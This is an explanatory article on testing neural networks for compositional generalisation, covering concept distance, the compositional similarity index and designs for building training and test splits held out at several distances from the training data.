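# Testing neural networks on held-out attribute combinations at increasing distance from the training data

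## Attributes, values and held-out combinations

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A neural network trained on pictures of red circles and blue squares has this ability if it can also handle a red square. Researchers test for it by keeping some combinations out of the training data, then measuring how well the network recognises or draws them.

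The ability matters because no dataset holds every combination. Ten attributes with ten values each make ten billion combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh showed in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) that most adjective-noun pairs never occur in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. Their examples of rare or missing pairs include ordinary ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple".

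### Eight combinations

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained image generators on pictures of single objects that differ in shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). Shape, colour and size are attributes, which are properties that vary across the data. A value is one setting of an attribute, such as red. A combination has one value for every attribute under test, such as "small red circle". "Red circle" is not a combination here because it has no value for size. Three attributes with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Papers also call an attribute a factor of variation, a concept or a concept variable, and Okawa and colleagues call a combination a "concept class".

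Uselis and colleagues label two attributes and let untested ones, such as position and rotation, vary freely. In one of their examples, eight training combinations, eight positions and twelve rotations make 768 distinct images. Each combination therefore covers many images, and the network is trained on none of the images that show a held-out combination.

The training distribution describes how often each kind of example occurs in training, and the test distribution does the same for testing. A test is in-distribution if the two distributions are the same and out-of-distribution otherwise. Held-out combinations make a rather extreme out-of-distribution test because their probability in training is exactly zero. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) start their definition of compositional generalisation from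 the condition that no combination may have a positive probability in both training and testing. Each value in a held-out combination normally still occurs in training as part of other combinations.

### Why a random split is a weak test

Researchers usually test a network by shuffling all the images and setting some aside. Suppose a researcher renders 100 pictures of each of the eight combinations, at different positions, and sends each picture to the training set with probability 0.8. The chance that the training set contains no small blue triangle is 0.2 to the power of 100, which is less than one in 10⁶⁹. For each small blue triangle in the test set, the training set has about 80 that differ only in position. A network can score perfectly by matching the test picture to these, so the score measures tolerance to changes of position rather than the ability to recombine attributes.

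Splitting the data by combination instead of by picture keeps the test combinations out of training, but a random split still leaves them close to the training data. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) proves that a random subset of fixed proportion almost surely contains every value of every attribute once the number of combinations is large. The training set also tends to include combinations very similar to the held-out ones. For example, ten attributes with two values each make 1,024 combinations, each with ten neighbours that differ from it in one value. If a random 80% of combinations go into training, the chance that a held-out combination has no neighbour in the training set is about one in ten million.

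*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) treats its random split as the in-distribution baseline because the same rule produced the training and test combinations, even though no combination appears in both sets.

A random split can hide how poorly a network handles combinations unlike those in its training data. In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to draw two small figures from a description of each. With random training examples, it reached an R² of 0.93 over all combinations (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always giving the average). When every training picture kept one of the two figures in a fixed base state, the same kind of network did just as well on pictures like those in training, but its R² over all combinations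 fell to −0.50.

### Why one held-out combination is not enough

Holding out a combination deliberately is better, but a single held-out combination gives only one data point. If the small blue triangle is held out, the closest of the seven training combinations are the large blue triangle, the small red triangle and the small blue circle. A crude system could look up these three and take a majority vote on each attribute. Two of the three are small, two are blue and two are triangles, so the vote would correctly return "small blue triangle", even though the system has no separate notion of size, colour or shape.

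Suppose the training set has only four combinations: the large red circle, the large red triangle, the large blue circle and the small red circle. On Okawa and colleagues' account, this is the smallest set from which a model could learn to change each attribute. The last three are now the closest to the small blue triangle, and each shares just one value with it. The vote returns "large red circle", which is wrong on every attribute. For the large blue triangle, which is closer to the training set, the vote gets the size right and ties on shape and colour. A system that had learned the three attributes separately would get both triangles right.

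A correct answer on one nearby combination therefore cannot distinguish the two systems, and a wrong answer is also hard to interpret, since small triangles might be hard to see. The systems differ in how their accuracy changes as the held-out combinations differ from the training combinations in more attributes. Real networks compare pixels or internal codes rather than lists of values, and may give colour more weight than shape, so the voting system is greatly simplified, but the problem it illustrates also occurs in real research. Camposampiero and colleagues point out that earlier studies each tested only one level of similarity. In some, test combinations shared one value with the nearest training combination, and in others they shared all but one. Both kinds of study reported "compositional generalisation", but their numbers are not comparable.

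### Three tests that look alike

Unseen combinations are easy to confuse with unseen values. Shape has no natural order, so the difference is easiest to see with size, measured in pixels.

| Test | Training data | Test image |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen combination of seen values | small circles, large triangles | small triangle |
| Unseen value inside the training range | circles 10 and 30 pixels wide | circle 20 pixels wide |
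| Unseen value beyond the training range (value extrapolation) | circles 10 and 20 pixels wide | circle 30 pixels wide |

Schott and colleagues built all three kinds of test from the same image sets. For unseen combinations they removed one corner of the grid of values, for in-between values they removed settings at regular intervals along each attribute, and for extrapolation they removed everything above a threshold. In Wiedemer and colleagues' formal definition, a problem is compositional only if each component, taken alone, covers the same set of values in training as in testing. The problem is interpolation if training omits values from the middle of that set, and extrapolation if it omits values from either end.

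The words "middle" and "end" apply only to values that have an order. *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations* (Deschenaux and Krawczuk, 2024) makes the same point about image generators, that asking for an intermediate value assumes some underlying quantity that ranks the samples. Shapes have no such ranking, which is why Schott and colleagues left shape out of their splits. If the training data contains only circles and triangles, a square is neither between them nor past them, but it is a new value and counts here as value extrapolation.

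Mixing up these tests leads to wrong conclusions about recombination. With an unseen combination, every part of the correct answer has already been correct for some training image, which is not true of an unseen value. If the training images contain no squares, a classifier with one output per shape is never trained to activate the output for "square", if it has one at all, so its failure on squares is no evidence about whether it can combine known shapes and colours. The errors also differ. On sizes or positions beyond the training range, the networks tested by Schott and colleagues predicted values too close to the training average, but they mostly still predicted the other attributes correctly.

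### What "interpolation" means

Researchers use "interpolation" in at least three senses, which causes some of the argument over whether networks "merely interpolate". One, just given, is predicting at a value between seen values, as with the 20-pixel circle.

Another definition is geometric. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) counts a prediction as interpolation when the new point lies in the convex hull of the training points, and as extrapolation otherwise. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the points, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. In one dimension it is the training range, but in many dimensions it is a tiny part of the space. For points spread evenly through a ball of *d* dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the training set has more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d*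 points, which is roughly eleven trillion for *d* = 100. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that working networks practically always extrapolate, and that hull membership is a poor guide to performance. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used this definition in an appendix and noted that, under it, even ordinary test data require extrapolation.

Each of the eight combinations can be written as three digits, with 0 for circle, red and large and 1 for triangle, blue and small. They are then the corners of a cube. The digits of the small blue triangle, (1,1,1), add up to 3, and those of every other corner add up to 2 or less. No weighted average of the other corners can reach 3, so the small blue triangle lies outside their hull. By symmetry, the same holds for every corner. Under the hull definition, every held-out combination is therefore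 extrapolation, whether it is near the training data or remote from it, so the definition can't be used to grade the combinations by distance.

The four-combination training set above is still enough to build the missing corner if weights may be negative, as long as they add up to one: (1,1,1) = (1,0,0) + (0,1,0) + (0,0,1) − 2 × (0,0,0). *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses "extrapolation" only for points that such sums can reach but averages cannot, and "hyperpolation" for points that neither can reach. If training contained only large objects, a small object would be a case of hyperpolation.

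The behavioural sense is answering by similarity to seen examples, as the voting system does. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) defended it in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, a reply to the hull argument. He compressed the last hidden layer of networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs to a few dimensions. With eight dimensions or fewer, nearly all test images fell inside the hull. Hull membership mattered little, however. At sixteen dimensions, where about half the test images fell outside, distance to the nearest training example predicted correct answers more reliably than membership did. This fits a network that answers by similarity but does not prove that the network works this way, since images far from all training examples may be harder for other reasons.

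From here on, "interpolation" without further qualification means answering by similarity. Papers vary in their usage. Some call any unseen combination whose values lie in the training range "compositional interpolation". *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games* (2020) uses "compositional generalisation by interpolation" for one group of its tests, with a warning not to confuse it with regular interpolation. Others use "extrapolation" for much the same thing. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) calls the prediction of outcomes for new feature combinations "compositional extrapolation", and in *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026), a model trained on two factors only separately "extrapolates" when it produces them together.

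### Where the question came from

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human abilities are systematic: anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They took this as evidence that thoughts have parts and that thinking operates on those parts. Neural networks, they argued, learn statistical associations, and nothing in their design guarantees that a network with one of these abilities will have the other. They accepted that a network could be built to implement a system of symbols. The dispute continues in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025), which rejects a recent claim to have met the challenge by training a network on many small grammars. Part of the difficulty is that "compositional" has several meanings. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes five that can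 be tested. Tests on held-out attribute combinations concern one of these, the systematic recombination of known parts.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the argument with SCAN, a dataset of 20,910 commands such as "jump twice", which a network must translate into actions (JUMP JUMP). On a random split, the best network got 99.8% of new commands right. In another split, "jump" appeared in training only on its own, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in every construction. The best network got 1.2% of the longer "jump" commands right. The random split was easy because the parts of its test commands appeared throughout the training set, some of them 83 times. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes the successful behaviour as "fuzzy, similarity-based", which is interpolation in the behavioural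 sense.

One objection is that seeing a word only in isolation gives a network little evidence that it is a verb like the others. A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), therefore recombined only words the network had already seen in use, and its results still suggested that networks don't learn systematic rules. Lake and Baroni also added a few composed "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining ones reached 38.3% with eight added commands and 88.4% with thirty-two, a gradual rise rather than the sudden one a learned rule should have produced.

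## Measuring how far a combination lies from the training data

Plotting accuracy against distance requires a definition of distance. Okawa and colleagues use a simple one, which they call concept distance: the number of attributes on which two combinations differ. For combinations *a* and *b* with *I* attributes each, the formula is

*d*(*a*, *b*) = 1[*a*₁ ≠ *b*₁] + 1[*a*₂ ≠ *b*₂] + … + 1[*a*_I ≠ *b*_I]

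where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A small red circle and a small blue triangle differ in colour and shape, so the distance between them is 2. In information theory the same count is called the Hamming distance.

The formula gives the distance between two combinations, but testing requires the distance from a combination *x* to the whole training set. This distance, *D*(*x*), is the smallest *d*(*x*, *t*) over all training combinations *t*.

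### Distances on the cube

For example, three-digit codes can again represent the eight combinations of shape, size and colour, but with the digits now in that order. The code 000 is the large red circle, and 111 is the small blue triangle. The training set is the same four combinations as before, 000, 100, 010 and 001.

| Held-out combination | From 000 | From 100 | From 010 | From 001 | Concept distance |
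|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 (small red triangle) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 101 (large blue triangle) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 (small blue circle) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 (small blue triangle) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Okawa and colleagues also draw the combinations as a graph, with an edge between any two that differ in exactly one value. For these eight combinations the graph is a cube, and the distance between two combinations is the number of edges on the shortest path between them.

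If every value of a held-out combination of *I* attributes occurs somewhere in training, the combination's distance is at most *I* − 1, because it shares at least one value with some training combination. The distance is also at least 1, because the combination itself is absent from training. With two attributes, such as an adjective and a noun, every held-out combination of seen values is therefore at distance 1, so distance can't distinguish between them. Three attributes allow distances of 1 and 2, and each further attribute allows one more level.

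### The compositional similarity index

Camposampiero and colleagues count shared values instead of differing ones, and they describe a whole split with one number. For each test combination, they find the training combination that shares the most values with it and count those shared values. The compositional similarity index, *c*, is the lowest of these counts across the test set. A test combination that shares *k* of its *I* values with its nearest training combination lies at distance *I* − *k*, so a split with index *c* contains distances up to *I* − *c*.

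Camposampiero and colleagues arrange the values of *c* as a ladder of difficulty. On the cube, where *I* = 3, it has four rungs.

| *c* | Example of a training set | Largest distance | Name of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 only | 3 | extrapolation |
| 1 | 000, 100, 010, 001 | 2 | disentangled compositional generalisation |
| 2 | all except 111 | 1 | entangled compositional generalisation |
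| 3 | all eight | 0 | in-distribution generalisation |

At *c* = 0, at least one test combination shares nothing with any training combination, so all its values are new. Here 111 is such a combination if the training data contain only large red circles, because nothing in them is small, blue or triangular. For *c* from 1 to *I* − 1, Camposampiero and colleagues require every value to occur in training, so only the combinations are new. At *c* = *I*, every test combination also occurs in training, and the test images differ from the training images only in things like position or noise.

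They expected low values of *c* to be harder for two reasons. The test combinations resemble the training data less, and a low *c* usually means fewer training combinations, so the network sees less variety. The example training sets in the table shrink from eight combinations to one as *c* falls. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to keep coverage (the fraction of all possible combinations that appears in training) about the same at every value of *c*, as Camposampiero and colleagues did in their experiments.

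Since *c* is a minimum, it describes only the most distant combinations in the test set. Suppose a researcher has three attributes with ten values each, marks *h* values of each attribute, and holds out every combination with at least two marked values. Combinations with a single marked value stay in training, so every value appears there. With *h* = 2, the test set has 96 combinations at distance 1 and 8 at distance 2. With *h* = 5, it has 375 at distance 1 and 125 at distance 2. Both splits have *c* = 1, but a network that got everything right at distance 1 and everything wrong at distance 2 would score 92% on the first and 75% on the second, assuming equal numbers of images per combination.

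The index also means little without the number of attributes. A split with *c* = 2 reaches distance 1 for three attributes and distance 4 for six.

### "Disentangled" and "entangled"

The two middle rungs are named for how a network might store its input. It may keep a separate code for each attribute, or it may store two attributes jointly, which is called an entangled representation. An entangled code for "small cube" has no separate part for "small" or "cube".

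Camposampiero and colleagues argue that a network which stores *n* attributes jointly can still pass a test with *c* ≥ *n*. Their example is a small blue cube, described by shape, size and colour. With *c* = 2, training includes small cubes in other colours, so a network with a joint code for shape and size can combine its code for "small cube" with "blue". With *c* = 1, training includes small things and cubes but no small cubes, so that network has had no chance to learn the code it needs, and only a network with separate codes for shape and size can pass. Each test is named for the least that a network needs to pass it, so a network with fully separate codes should pass both.

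Camposampiero and colleagues illustrated the argument with a small simulation. They took six attributes with eight values each, assigned random vectors to the values, and measured how similar the codes of a test combination and a training combination became as the two shared more values. With a separate vector for each attribute, combinations that shared one value already had a similarity of about one sixth, on a scale where identical codes score 1. With one joint vector for the first *n* attributes, sharing only some of those *n* values gave no similarity, because each combination of the *n* values had its own unrelated vector. They chose these codes by hand, so the simulation shows what each way of storing attributes would imply, not which one trained networks use.

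The argument also relies on how Camposampiero and colleagues build their splits, which ensures that any *c* values of a test combination occur together somewhere in training. The index alone does not guarantee this. Suppose the training set has every combination on the cube except the two small triangles. The small red triangle shares two values with the large red triangle, and the small blue triangle shares two with the large blue one, so *c* = 2 and the test counts as "entangled". But a network that stores shape and size jointly would fail, because it has never seen a small triangle. If the researcher had labelled only shape and size, the same split would have *c* = 1 and count as "disentangled".

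Concept distance is 1 under either labelling, but it can also be the same for cases that differ in important ways. When the small blue triangle is the only combination missing from training, it is at distance 1, and all three pairs of its values (small and blue, small and triangle, blue and triangle) occur in training. The small red triangle is also at distance 1 in the four-combination training set, but "small" and "triangle" never occur together there. A joint code for shape and size could be enough for the first triangle but not for the second. To distinguish such cases, a researcher has to list which values occur together in training as well as count differences.

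### What the count leaves out

Okawa and colleagues caution that their distance "serves only as a null model", because the attributes are different kinds of property and each can take various values. A null model is a deliberately simple assumption, here that all differences are equal. It provides a baseline for detecting that some differences matter more than others.

The distance counts all attributes equally. In dSprites, a set of simple black-and-white images that Camposampiero and colleagues use, an object has one of three shapes and one of 32 horizontal positions. Moving the object one position to the right adds 1 to the distance, and so does changing its shape, although one change may be far easier for the network to handle than the other. The number of values an attribute can take also affects the distance. Two random combinations match half the time on an attribute with two equally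 common values, but rarely on car type in the Cars3D dataset, which has 183 types.

The count also doesn't reflect how different two values are. By this measure, red is as far from orange as from blue, and a circle 10 pixels wide is as far from one of 11 pixels as from one of 100. A researcher can hold out a block of combinations at the corner of the grid, such as the largest objects at the far right, or a block of the same dimensions in the middle, and the distances can be identical. Camposampiero and colleagues point out that a block away from the corner is easier for a network that can interpolate but not extrapolate, even if it has not learned to treat the attributes separately. For attributes without an order, such as shape, the position of the block makes no difference. The size and number of held-out blocks can also vary while *c* stays the same.

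Weights could correct some of this, for example by counting a change from red to orange as 0.2 and a change from red to blue as 1. But weights based on human judgements of similarity may not suit the network, and weights based on the network's own errors make it circular to say that distance predicts errors. The plain count is crude, but the researcher can define it before training anything.

The distance also doesn't account for frequency, so a training combination at distance 1 counts the same whether training has one image of it or a thousand. But Okawa and colleagues found that their image generators needed enough examples of a changed attribute before they could apply the change to new combinations.

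A more serious problem is that a combination can be at distance 1 because one of its values is new. If all the training objects are large, the small red circle differs from the large red circle in only one attribute, so its distance is 1. But no training image contains a small object, so this is value extrapolation. If training includes all four large combinations, each small one shares two values with its nearest neighbour, and the count alone gives the split *c* = 2, which would put it on the "entangled" rung. An index of 0 guarantees that some values are new, but a split with new values can also have a higher index. The check for unseen values therefore has to come before measuring distance.

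Even when every attribute value appears in training, the count does not reflect whether an attribute ever changes by itself in the training data. Okawa and colleagues also tried a training set of 000, 100, 001 and 111. Each of the four remaining combinations is at distance 1, so by the count this set is closer to its test combinations than the set in the first table, which leaves 111 at distance 2. But the only small object in this set is a triangle, and no two of its combinations differ only in size. The generator drew small triangles when asked for small circles.

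### Averaging over several neighbours

Distance to the nearest training combination works well on a cube, where a researcher can choose and check every combination. Datasets with many attributes are harder to control. *ConTSG-Bench* (Lan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares systems that generate time series, such as heart recordings or traffic levels, from a description. One of its datasets describes the shape of a heart recording by eight attributes, including heart rate and rhythm. These attributes allow 131,625 combinations, but the training set has 17,418 recordings, so at least 86% of the combinations are missing from it.

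In such data, a single training item can determine the result. One unusual recording, or one with a wrong label, can bring a remote test combination to distance 1. Wrong labels are a realistic worry because a language model assigned the attribute values in several of the datasets. Lan and colleagues instead average the Hamming distance over the *k* training items nearest to the test item:

*d*_knn(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [*d*(*x*, *t*₁) + … + *d*(*x*, *t*_k)]

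where *t*₁ to *t*_k are those *k* items. Suppose *k* = 5, and two test combinations each have a nearest neighbour at distance 1. If the first has fifty training items at that distance, its average is 1. If the second has only one, and the next four items are at distance 3, its average is (1 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/5 = 2.6. The average is therefore sensitive to frequency, which the minimum ignores.

However, the average does not sharply separate seen from unseen combinations. A combination that occurs once in training and has four further neighbours at distance 2 has an average of 1.6, which is higher than the 1.0 of the first combination above, which never occurs in training. The result also depends on *k*, and all attributes still have equal weight. Lan and colleagues use the average to rank the test items and compare the closest 20% with the farthest 20%. These groups are defined within each dataset,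 so the "farthest" items in a densely covered dataset may be nearer to their training data than the "closest" items in a sparse one.

### Held out by a rule, but not far away

Data held out by a rule can still resemble the training data, as Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) found in *MOOD*, although researchers often assume otherwise. Their benchmark tests methods for detecting when a network that predicts crystal properties is given an unfamiliar material. Fifteen yes-or-no rules, such as "contains oxygen" or "has a cubic structure", each split a dataset in two. The larger group supplies the training data, and the smaller one becomes the "out-of-distribution" test set.

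To check how different the groups were, Yu and colleagues described each material by 132 numbers based on its chemical elements, such as atomic radii. They averaged these numbers within each group and measured the distance between the averages. In several cases, the "out-of-distribution" group selected for high crystal symmetry was closer to the average of the larger group than a random sample of the larger group was. Yu and colleagues explain that highly symmetrical crystals tend to lie near the centre of the training data.

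The 132 numbers describe only the elements, so these crystals could still be unusual in structure. However, the networks' errors also suggest that some held-out groups are close to the training data. Yu and colleagues combined datasets, networks and rules into 264 settings, and in 111 of them the average error on the "out-of-distribution" group was no higher than on ordinary test materials. For refractive index, one network had an average error of 0.50 on ordinary test materials but 0.16 on held-out perovskites, a family of crystals with a common type of formula. Low error does not prove that a group is close to the training data, because some groups may be easier to predict, but it does show that a rule may fail to produce a hard test.

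Distance between averages is a different measure from concept distance, and it can be zero even when no held-out combination occurs in training. On the cube, suppose the training set is 000, 110, 101 and 011, and the other four combinations are held out. Both groups have the same average, (½, ½, ½), but each held-out combination is at concept distance 1 from the training set.

The warning still applies to attribute tests, because a rule can exclude combinations that are close to the training data. Suppose again that there are ten two-valued attributes, which give 1,024 combinations. If a researcher holds out every small triangle and trains on the rest, each of the 256 held-out combinations is at distance 1, because it has a training neighbour that differs only in size. If the researcher instead trains on a random 10% of the combinations, about 35% of the held-out combinations (0.9¹⁰) have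 none of their ten neighbours in training, so they are at distance 2 or more.

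## Building training and test splits at several distances

To test at several distances, a researcher has to choose the test combinations before training begins. The steps are to find data with known attributes, decide which attributes define a combination, choose a rule for holding combinations out, apply it, and check the result.

### Data with known attributes

Most researchers use images that a program drew from a list of attribute values, because they then know every attribute of every image. A common choice is dSprites, which has one picture for every combination of three shapes (square, ellipse and heart), six sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. *Is Disentanglement all you need?* (2021) gives the total as 737,280 pictures. Because no combination is missing, researchers can hold out any of them and still have pictures to test on.

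Camposampiero and colleagues used dSprites and five other datasets. The number of values for each attribute is in brackets.

| Dataset | Images | Attributes that define a combination | Free attribute | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | flat white shapes | shape (3), size (6), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) | rotation | 18,432 |
| Shapes3D | a rendered solid in a room | floor colour (10), wall colour (10), object colour (10), size (8), shape (4) | orientation | 32,000 |
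| MPI3D | photographs of objects on a robot arm | colour (6), shape (6), height (3), background colour (3), two arm positions (40 each) | size | 518,400 |
| CLEVR | detailed renderings of solids | shape (3), size (3), material (2), colour (8) | none | 144 |
| Cars3D | rendered car models | orientation (24), elevation (4), type (183) | height | 17,568 |
| I-RAVEN | single panels from visual puzzles | shape (5), size (6), colour (10) | rotation | 300 |

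### Task-relevant and free attributes

The network has to predict the task-relevant attributes, and only these count towards distance. Free attributes vary from image to image, but the network does not have to predict them.

Camposampiero and colleagues left rotation free in dSprites because it is ambiguous. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so a network could not be expected to give its angle. Uselis and colleagues instead kept only the hearts, which look different at every angle, so they could use rotation as one of their two labelled attributes.

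An attribute with only two values causes another difficulty because holding out one value affects half of the images. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore left size free in MPI3D, and Schott and colleagues never split their data along two-valued attributes. Values that look too similar can also spoil a test. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) removed the cones and hexagonal objects from MPI3D because they were hard to tell from its pyramids and cylinders.

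Free attributes such as rotation still need care. If all the training squares were upright, a network could use rotation as a clue to shape and then fail on tilted squares for reasons unrelated to the held-out combinations. Uselis and colleagues avoided this by sampling the same number of images for every training combination and choosing the free values uniformly at random.

### Holding out one corner

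In the simplest design, the researcher marks some values of each attribute, such as the largest sizes and the rightmost positions, and holds out every combination made up entirely of marked values. These combinations fill one corner of a grid with one axis per attribute. Schott and colleagues used this design for their test of unseen combinations.

Holding out a corner needs only one training run, but it cannot produce a distance above 1. Replacing any one marked value with an unmarked one gives a combination outside the corner, so every held-out combination has a training neighbour that differs in a single attribute. This is true even if the corner takes up most of the grid. Schott and colleagues put about 30% of the data into training and 70% into testing in all their splits, so that the scores would be comparable. To hold out a corner of that size in a grid with three attributes, the researcher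 has to mark about 89% of the values of each attribute (0.89³ ≈ 0.7).

With three or more attributes, every pair of values still occurs together somewhere in training, so a network that stores two attributes jointly may pass the test.

### Holding out one pair at a time

Montero and colleagues removed every training image that combined a chosen value or range of one attribute with a chosen value or range of another. In dSprites, they held out all squares in the right half of the image, whatever their size, rotation or vertical position. The training data still included squares on the left, and ellipses and hearts on both sides. In Shapes3D, they held out pill-shaped objects in colours from the second half of the spectrum, such as blue and purple, and in MPI3D, they held out cylinders in half of the vertical positions.

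Montero and colleagues contrast removing all squares in the right half of the image with a much easier test that holds out a single combination of all the attributes, such as a square with one particular size, rotation and position. The easier test removes one of the 737,280 dSprites pictures and leaves nearly identical ones in training, while removing the right-hand squares takes out 122,880 pictures, a sixth of the dataset. Montero and colleagues suggest that some earlier reports of success may have relied on the easier test.

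The distance is again 1, because a right-hand square differs from a right-hand heart only in shape and from a left-hand square only in position. But "square" and "right" never occur together in training, so a joint code for shape and position does not help.

The main drawback is the amount of training required. The split with right-hand squares tests only shape and horizontal position, and testing every pair of attributes requires training a separate network for each. With *I* attributes there are *I*(*I* − 1)/2 pairs. Camposampiero and colleagues ran such pair-wise tests on five of their datasets, using between two and five attributes from each. That gave 27 pairs, so with five repetitions each type of network needed 135 training runs. In total they trained more than 3,600 networks this way. Each network predicted only the two attributes in its pair, and its training data lacked about 10%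 of the combinations. A solver chose which values to mark, with a penalty for removing far more values of one attribute than of the other.

### The (n, k) grid

Uselis and colleagues also label two attributes, but they hold out combinations across the whole grid. Each attribute has *n* values, and each value appears in exactly *k* training combinations. If the values are numbered, value 1 of one attribute goes with values 1 to *k* of the other, value 2 goes with values 2 to *k* + 1, and so on, returning to 1 after *n*. For *n* = 4 and *k* = 2, the grid looks like this:

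| | Shape 1 | Shape 2 | Shape 3 | Shape 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour 1 | train | train | test | test |
| Colour 2 | test | train | train | test |
| Colour 3 | test | test | train | train |
| Colour 4 | train | test | test | train |

In general, *nk* combinations are for training and *n*(*n* − *k*) for testing, so coverage is *k*/*n*. If an attribute has more than *n* values, Uselis and colleagues pick values spread over its range. For example, with ten colours and *n* = 3, they would take every third colour.

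The main advantage of this design is that it balances the values. Squares are as common in training as circles, so a poor score on squares cannot be due to their rarity. A researcher can also change coverage while keeping the total number of images the same, by raising *k* and drawing fewer images of each combination.

At the smallest setting, *k* = 1, each colour occurs with only one shape, so a network can give both correct labels in training by looking at colour alone. Its failure on new combinations would not show that it was unable to separate the attributes, because the training data did not require it to.

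Two attributes allow only distance 1, so the design measures the effect of coverage at a fixed distance. Plotting accuracy against distance would require at least one more labelled attribute.

### The orthotopic algorithm

Camposampiero and colleagues designed their algorithm to test all the attributes together. The researcher first sets a threshold for each attribute and marks the values at or above it. If an attribute has no natural order, the researcher has to choose one. For I-RAVEN, Camposampiero and colleagues ordered the shapes by their number of corners. The algorithm then cuts several overlapping orthotopes, which are boxes in any number of dimensions, out of the training data.

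The published procedure has six lines:

1. Take the data, the task-relevant attributes and the chosen similarity index *c*.
2. List every set of *c* + 1 attributes. For *c* = 1, these are all the pairs.
3. Go through the sets one at a time.
4. For the current set, look only at the attributes in it and ignore the others.
5. Remove from training every image that has a marked value on all the attributes in the set.
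6. After the last set, return the remaining images as the training set and the removed ones as the test set.

A comment beside line 2 gives the set size as *c*, but the formula on that line gives *c* + 1, and only the formula produces the intended splits. If each set had *c* attributes, setting *c* = 1 would remove every image with a marked value, so the marked values would never appear in training.

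The result is the same as holding out every combination with more than *c* marked values. Changing one attribute can lower the number of marked values by at most one, so a held-out combination with *m* marked values is at distance *m* − *c* from the training set. Since *m* is at most *I*, the distances range from 1 to *I* − *c*.

Pair-wise testing needs many networks because each is trained with only one box removed from its data. The orthotopic algorithm removes all the boxes from the same training data, so one network can be used for all the tests. The number of boxes still grows with the number of attributes, but the number of training runs does not. Camposampiero and colleagues write that the older method scales as *I* to the power *c*, where *c* is the number of attributes considered together. But if *c* is the similarity index, each set has *c* + 1 attributes and the power is *c* +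 1. Their appendix describes the growth as quadratic for *c* = 1, which matches a power of *c* + 1. With the six attributes of MPI3D, the older method would need 15 networks for *c* = 1 and 20 for *c* = 2, while the orthotopic algorithm needs one for each value of *c*.

| Design | Networks to train | Distances | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corner | 1 | 1 | all pairs of values can still occur together in training |
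| One pair at a time | *I*(*I* − 1)/2 for all pairs | 1 | each network tests only one pair |
| (*n*, *k*) grid | 1 for each choice of *n* and *k* | 1 | only two attributes |
| Orthotopic | 1 for each value of *c* | 1 to *I* − *c* | can remove much of the data |

A researcher who cares about only some pairs of attributes can create an intermediate design by running the orthotopic algorithm on those pairs alone, which leaves more data for training.

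### A grid with 64 combinations

Suppose the attributes are size, brightness and horizontal position, and each has four values. The researcher marks the upper two values of each attribute as "high". Of the 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, 8 have no high values, 24 have one, 24 have two and 8 have three.

For *c* = 1, the algorithm goes through three pairs of attributes. It first removes the 16 combinations in which size and brightness are both high. Size and position are also both high in 16 combinations, but 8 of these have high brightness too and are already gone, so the algorithm removes 8 more. For brightness and position, it removes the last 8. The training set shrinks from 64 combinations to 48, then 40, then 32.

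| *c* | Held out | Training | Test, distance 1 | Test, distance 2 | Test, distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | three high values | 56 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | at least two high values | 32 | 24 | 8 | 0 |
| 0 | at least one high value | 8 | 24 | 24 | 8 |

The row for *c* = 0 tests value extrapolation, so its 24 combinations at distance 1 are not comparable to the 24 in the row above.

A network can score 75% on the *c* = 1 split by getting everything right at distance 1 and everything wrong at distance 2, which suggests that it depends on close neighbours. It can also score 75% by getting three quarters right at each distance, which suggests that its errors are unrelated to distance.

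Reporting the two distances separately distinguishes these cases. The *c* = 1 split also tests the same trained network at both distances, whereas comparing scores for different values of *c* requires a new network and a different training set for each value. With more attributes, a single *c* = 1 split covers every distance from 1 to *I* − 1.

### Keeping the training set the same size

In the 64-combination grid, the training set shrinks from 56 combinations to 8 as *c* goes from 2 to 0. To keep the training sets closer in size, the researcher can mark fewer values when *c* is low and more when it is high. Marking one value per attribute for *c* = 0, two for *c* = 1 and three for *c* = 2 gives training sets of 27, 32 and 37 combinations, instead of 8, 32 and 56.

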